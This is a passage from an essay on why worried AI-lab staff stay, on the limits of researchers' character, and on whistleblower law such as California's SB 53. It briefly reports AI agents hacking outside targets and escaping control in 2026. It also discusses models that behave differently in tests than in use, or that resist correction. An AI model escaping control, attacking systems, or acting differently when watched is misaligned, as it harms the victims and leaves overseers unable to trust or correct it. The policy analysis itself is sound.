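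Another limit is that even a company with good intentions can delay only as long as its lead lasts. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If American companies are a few months apart and at most a year ahead of Chinese ones, none of them could wait that long without falling behind and losing the influence that being ahead was supposed to provide. Lifland thinks safety would require many years. So even if all four claims are true, the race argument justifies a careful company only in building AI and slowing down slightly. Getting the time Amodei wants would take an agreement among rivals.

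### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Haber's chlorine had no peaceful purpose on the battlefield, and hydrogen bombs have no medical use. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. An AI researcher who holds back may therefore delay real benefits, which makes continuing easier to defend than it was for a weapons scientist. The benefits are a weaker reason to hurry than to continue, because a cure that arrives a year late still saves everyone who falls ill afterwards, while extinction would be permanent. But the cure would come too late for people who die during that year, and there is real moral disagreement about how to weigh their deaths against a small change in the risk of extinction.

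Unlike the chemists at Ypres, who wanted the gas to work, AI staff such as Hubinger fear that their technology will escape its makers' control, which would kill the makers too. Self-interest ought to strengthen restraint, but it may instead strengthen the race argument, because someone who expects to die if a careless rival wins has a personal reason to try to win first.

Staff at AI companies can check the race argument more easily than most weapons scientists could. Biologists at Biopreparat had to rely on what the KGB told them about rivals, and physicists at Los Alamos could only guess. An AI researcher can test a competitor's latest public model in an afternoon, but not its unreleased ones. There is little doubt that rivals exist, so staff are mostly uncertain about what those rivals intend and what they would do if everyone else slowed down.

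Speaking out and leaving are also far safer than they were for Rotblat, who needed a cover story to leave Los Alamos, or Pasechnik, who had to defect. Coxon publicly announced his reasons on the day he resigned, and Hubinger and Marks agreed with much of what he said while still employed by the company he had criticised. Whistleblowers who reveal confidential information may still need legal protection, but a researcher who only wants to resign and say why faces far less risk than a Soviet scientist did. Fear is therefore a poor explanation of why so many worried people stay.

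### Why the worried stay

Many staff with doubts believe they can do more good inside the companies. Alignment researchers need access to the most advanced models, which the companies have. If they all resigned, the people with the fewest doubts would remain, as in the project where half of the troubled staff quit each year. Insiders can also make a warning more credible. Coxon's posts would probably have carried less weight if the leader of Anthropic's alignment research had not endorsed them.

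This defence, which America's scientific advisers in the 1950s also gave for staying, suits some jobs better than others. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour may reduce the risk every day, while someone who makes pretraining more efficient mostly brings powerful AI closer. Even safety work can speed up the race, because customers prefer models that do what they ask. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, since more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better. That argument is convenient for researchers who want to believe that all their company's work is safety work.

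AI staff can threaten to leave together, which gives them at least one kind of power that those advisers lacked. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, about 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. A company would find a similar threat over the pace of development very hard to ignore, because it could not quickly replace most of its researchers. The July signers made no such threat. One resignation takes very little labour from a company, so Coxon's exit mattered mainly for its publicity.

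Money gives people another reason to stay. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was planning to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Anthropic has since listed at $83 a share, and the price reached $98.85 on the morning Amodei announced the training delay.

Technology companies usually give employees their shares in instalments over about four years. Suppose a researcher is due to receive 40,000 shares, a quarter each year. If she resigns after the first year, she gives up 30,000 shares, worth almost $3 million at that price. She may hesitate without being greedy, because she may have planned to buy a house, support her parents or give most of the money to charity. She may also find the race argument more convincing because it gives her a reason to stay and keep the shares.

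Wealth can also make it easier for a researcher to object, refuse an assignment or leave, because once she has sold enough shares to live on, she no longer needs the salary. This matters because senior people, who Marks says worry most, have usually been there longest and have the most shares to sell. Companies generally make employees wait some months after a listing before they can sell. If many more of Anthropic's worried staff leave once that period ends, money was probably keeping some of them there. If few do, the race argument and the attraction of the work would look like better explanations for why they stay.

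## How much can rest on researchers' character

Companies and governments can hire researchers for their character, which is cheap but achieves little. They can also rely on decent staff to restrain their leaders, but this works only under certain conditions. Or they can treat researchers' character as a reason to do without outside rules, but it has a poor record as a substitute for them.

### Hiring

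People who want to cause mass harm are so rare that even an excellent test for screening them out would mostly flag innocent applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply to an AI company and one of them wants to cause mass harm. A test that catches 90 per cent of such people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else would flag about 500 harmless applicants, and each flagged person would have about a 1 in 560 chance of being dangerous. Real personality tests are probably much less accurate. People also change after they join, as Ivins may have done.

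Limiting what one person can do alone is more effective. If copying a model's weights requires a colleague's approval, a thief needs an accomplice. If each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being willing to steal the weights, the chance that both members of a given pair are willing is 1 in 100 million, provided neither recruits the other. American nuclear forces have long used a two-person rule for the same reason.

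Hiring people who will hold back from harmful work is harder. A company with a good reputation probably attracts more scrupulous applicants, which fits Schneider's experiments on immoral work. But Coxon's description of his colleagues at Anthropic suggests that scruples can lead people to join a race as well as to leave one. Questionnaires on moral reasoning predict behaviour only weakly, and a clever applicant can guess the right answers. An employer might learn more by asking what applicants have given up for a principle, although a 25-year-old may never have had to give up anything.

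### Staff and their leaders

Leaders have to listen to employees they cannot replace. OpenAI's staff used this power in 2023 to force Altman's return, overruling the board that had the formal duty to oversee him. Whether or not the board had good reasons for dismissing him, employees could use the same power to protect a reckless chief executive as well as to stop one.

An employee who objects alone has much less power. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can hardly tell who is right, and colleagues who suspect retaliation may keep quiet whether or not it happened.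 *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar claim in a lawsuit in June.

Outside attention can give such people more influence. Sayidali and colleagues report that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection, but that OpenAI backed down over his nearly $2 million in shares after press coverage. An internal check therefore depends partly on whether staff can credibly threaten to take a concern outside the company.

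### Codes of conduct in biology

Biologists have already debated whether a profession can police itself with a written code. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required countries to declare certain facilities and might have allowed visits to them. It instead proposed talks on a few narrower subjects, including codes of conduct for scientists, as Roffey, Hart and Kuhlau recount in *Critical Guidance*. Codes entered the negotiations partly as an alternative to outside checks.

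In November 2005 the InterAcademy Panel, a global network of science academies, issued a statement of principles that nearly 70 national academies endorsed. Under these principles, scientists should consider the foreseeable consequences of their work, and a good conscience does not excuse ignoring possible misuse. They should also refuse research that can only do harm and report breaches of the convention to the authorities.

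Many weapons scientists could have signed that statement sincerely. Haber thought gas would save lives, and many employees of Biopreparat could tell themselves that their work was defensive. Guillemin's history of the secret programmes gives little reason to expect a code to restrain scientists much. Scientists at the Soviet military institutes knew about a binding treaty and carried on, so a voluntary promise would hardly have stopped them.

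Self-regulation also attracted criticism in ordinary biology. Since 1976, guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health have relied on committees at each institution to review genetic engineering experiments. Companies that take no federal money can choose whether to follow the guidelines. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, examined the committees' minutes and criticized the system in a report titled *Mandate for Failure*.

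Roffey and colleagues make a more modest case for codes, arguing that drafting one is valuable in itself because the long consultations make scientists think about misuse. Most scientists already worked under rules on laboratory safety, but many did not know about the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Rappert (2007), in *Codes of conduct and biological weapons*, gave a mixed assessment of what codes had achieved and urged supporters to think harder about what they wanted codes to do.

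Discussing a code of conduct while writing it may be enough to raise awareness, even if nobody reads the finished code, but a code meant to stop people needs someone to enforce it. Roffey and colleagues wanted a panel of senior scientists at each biodefence institute, reporting to an independent national committee, and an international ombudsman whom worried scientists could approach. Canada already had a national committee that published yearly reports, but the deputy defence minister and the chief of the defence staff had to approve its members, which gave the defence department a say in who reviewed its work.

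### California's experiment

The safety policies of AI companies resemble these codes, except that California has made them partly binding. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes a justification within 30 days. It can even drop a promise, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development.

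*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a compromise. Companies design their own precautions because they have much of the expertise. Government bodies check their claims, so the state doesn't have to take researchers' word for what they have done. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

The hacking by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fell outside the disclosure rules in California's SB 53, as did similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Developers have to report a loss of control only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, although they must also report some deception by a model. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, notes that the governor had vetoed an earlier, broader bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator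 who wrote SB 53.

All three companies disclosed the incidents anyway. This is some evidence that voluntary conduct can go beyond the law, although the AI company Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's victims, could have announced the attack if OpenAI had not. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training. A company that believes it behaves responsibly has a reason to want such a rule, because it would also bind competitors that keep quiet.

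### From worry to disclosure

A researcher who is worried about a danger needs someone to report it to and protection from her employer if she does. Suppose she works on preventing dangerous incidents and finds that a new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Her manager tells her to drop the subject. Under SB 53, she can report the danger to California's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to a colleague with the power to investigate, and no contract can forbid this. If she works for a large developer, she can also use an anonymous internal channel. The company then has to tell her every month what it is doing about her report and inform its directors every quarter.

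If the company dismisses her, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule makes retaliation easier to prove, but it would probably not have helped the executive OpenAI dismissed in January, because the concerns described in her case do not fit the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

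That definition requires a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, acted criminally without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a danger to 49 people would not qualify, and neither would a cyberattack that a person ordered, however large. New York's law protects reports of significant danger to even one person. A researcher would struggle to estimate whether a new kind of failure might kill 40 people or 60, and may stay silent if her legal protection depends on the answer.

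The law also excludes risks from lawful federal activity. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* compares this with the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but harmed people's health. Employees who worry about military uses of AI, as the signers of February's open letter did, may therefore have no protection if they report those uses as catastrophic risks.

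Under SB 53, only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. That group might include everyone in information security or only a small safety team, and a court may have to decide. Other employees are protected when they report a violation of the law, including SB 53. The act doesn't protect contractors, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

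The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A dismissed employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to block the dismissal, which should deter companies more than the fine.

SB 53 does not protect public statements, so Coxon could not have relied on it if he had posted his warning on social media while still employed. He might not have counted as a covered employee either, since he worked on pretraining. There are reasons to limit public disclosure. A researcher who publishes the details of a dangerous ability may help someone use it, and the unilateralist's curse applies here too, since one mistaken employee is enough to release those details. A confidential report to a competent official avoids most of that danger. But non-disparagement agreements restrict opinions as well as secrets, and a researcher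 can call her company reckless without explaining how to make a weapon.

A right to refuse tasks would help people who want to limit their part in a project without leaving it or reporting anyone. California forbids employers to punish staff for refusing to break the law. It doesn't generally protect staff who refuse lawful work they consider dangerous, although American law has long allowed many doctors and nurses to refuse to assist in abortions. With such a right, an engineer could decline to work on self-improving AI and keep her job and her unvested shares. The company could give the task to someone else, so the project might continue unchanged. But managers would learn how many people objected, which is hard to discover when objecting can end a career.

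### Someone able to act

Protecting whistleblowers achieves little if the officials who receive their reports cannot act on them. California's Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports from companies but, according to the Institute for Law & AI, lacks clear powers to make them change their behaviour. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law, and no federal agency has established authority over these risks. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* adds that companies do not have to report the specifics of a catastrophic risk before it causes harm, which leaves the moral burden of warning anyone to a loosely defined group of employees.

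California has acted more forcefully since the July hack. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. In November he sued. His department's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. An official with a subpoena can demand documents that a petition could not obtain, but this investigation began only after the harm had happened.

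Nobody outside the government can yet say how often AI staff have made disclosures under SB 53. The attorney general's yearly reports on these disclosures begin in January 2027 and will contain only anonymous, combined information. A low number could mean that employees see few catastrophic risks, that they do not trust the channel, or that companies fix problems internally.

Federal protection was still a proposal in August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. In June he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, adding contractors. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this standard to California's. They note that existing law might not have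 protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the July escape and warned a government body.

Another proposal could weaken existing rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a draft in the House of Representatives that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so staff at AI companies in California might lose some of their protection unless the federal law replaced it.

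The European Union's whistleblower directive protects contractors as well as employees, along with relatives who might face retaliation. It also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public. The EU's AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of the act. But a researcher who is worried about something dangerous but lawful may still have to identify a rule her employer has broken in order to be protected.

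### When the work needs fewer people

Whistleblower laws depend on dangerous work needing people who might object to it. Amodei worries that AI will free autocrats from needing such people, and it could do the same for companies in his own industry. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers still direct and review the work, so they can still refuse. But one engineer directing many AI agents may be able to do what once required a whole team's consent.

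The hypothetical weapons project has 1,000 qualified candidates. If AI reduced its posts from 200 to 20, the share of candidates who would have to refuse before it ran short of staff would rise from 80 to 98 per cent. The chance that at least one employee reported the project to the authorities in a given year would also fall, from 87 to 18 per cent, if each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so.

The few who remained might be harder to replace, which would give each of them more bargaining power, but only until AI could do their jobs too. They would probably also be the people the leaders trusted most.

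AI developers can also train models to refuse. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 describes how the company wants the model to behave. It argues that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed many people's cooperation, and that Claude should refuse to help with them, as a soldier or an official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If this training works, automation need not remove every check. A model has no career or shares to lose, so it might even refuse more consistently than a frightened employee.

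Because a company controls how its model is trained, its chief executive can order staff to make the model refuse less, though no such order can change an engineer's conscience. The people told to carry out that order are then the last human check, and there may be only a handful of them. A government that takes over a model's weights could have its own specialists retrain it in the same way.

Copies of one model are also likely to make the same choice, so adding copies adds labour but barely changes the chance that any of them will refuse an order. If 20 employees each have an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting to an order, the chance that at least one objects is 88 per cent. If 20 copies of a model receive the same order, and the model has a 10 per cent chance of having learned to refuse it, the chance that any copy refuses is still about 10 per cent.

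Developers can't be sure what they have taught a model, either. Amodei calls training "more an art than a science" and writes that models can behave differently under different circumstances, so a model that refuses in a test might comply in real use. He also worries about the opposite failure, in which a model takes a moral idea to an extreme and, for example, decides to exterminate humanity because people eat animals. A model independent enough to resist a corrupt leader might also resist an honest one trying to correct a fault in it.

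Anthropic's constitution deals with this conflict by allowing Claude to decline openly, like a conscientious objector, but not to deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it. For the time being it also rules out unauthorised whistleblowing. This seems sensible while models can misread a situation, but it means that a model can at best replace human refusal and dissent, while disclosure still requires a person who knows what happened. Regulators could keep disclosure possible by requiring several named employees to approve a new training run or any change to what a model refuses, and by protecting those employees if they report what they saw.

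### The people behind the rules

Legislators, inspectors and judges also need good character, and they can fail as badly as researchers. Even an honest attorney general has to work with the law that legislators pass. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists amendments to SB 53 that removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm.

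Overseers may also share the interests of the people they oversee. One of Ziosi's co-authors on the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53 has since joined Anthropic, another now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI. Such moves bring expertise into government and knowledge of the law into companies. They may also tempt an official to be lenient with a future employer, even if none of these people has done anything wrong.

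This objection shows that rules cannot replace character, but they can make restraint depend on much less of it. Rotblat and Pasechnik had to give up a great deal, whereas a safety researcher with effective legal protection would only have to file a report. The Swedish registers suggest that able people are quite willing to do good when it takes little sacrifice. If so, making restraint easier should produce more of it, even if no one's character improves.

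Rules can also weaken the race argument, which personal virtue cannot do. A conscientious researcher may keep working because a rival would not stop, but that excuse no longer holds if the same limit binds the rival and inspectors can check. Amodei accepts that some government action will be necessary, but warns that regulations often backfire and should impose as little burden as possible. Inspectors need enough integrity to report what they find, but they do not have to give up a career or a fortune to do so.

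Outside checks work best when the people doing them have different employers and motives. An attorney general may want votes, a journalist may want a story, and a competitor may want an advantage, so a company would have to mislead all of them to hide a danger. Soviet biologists had no outsiders like these checking their work, and the Biological Weapons Convention did not give inspectors the right to enter laboratories.
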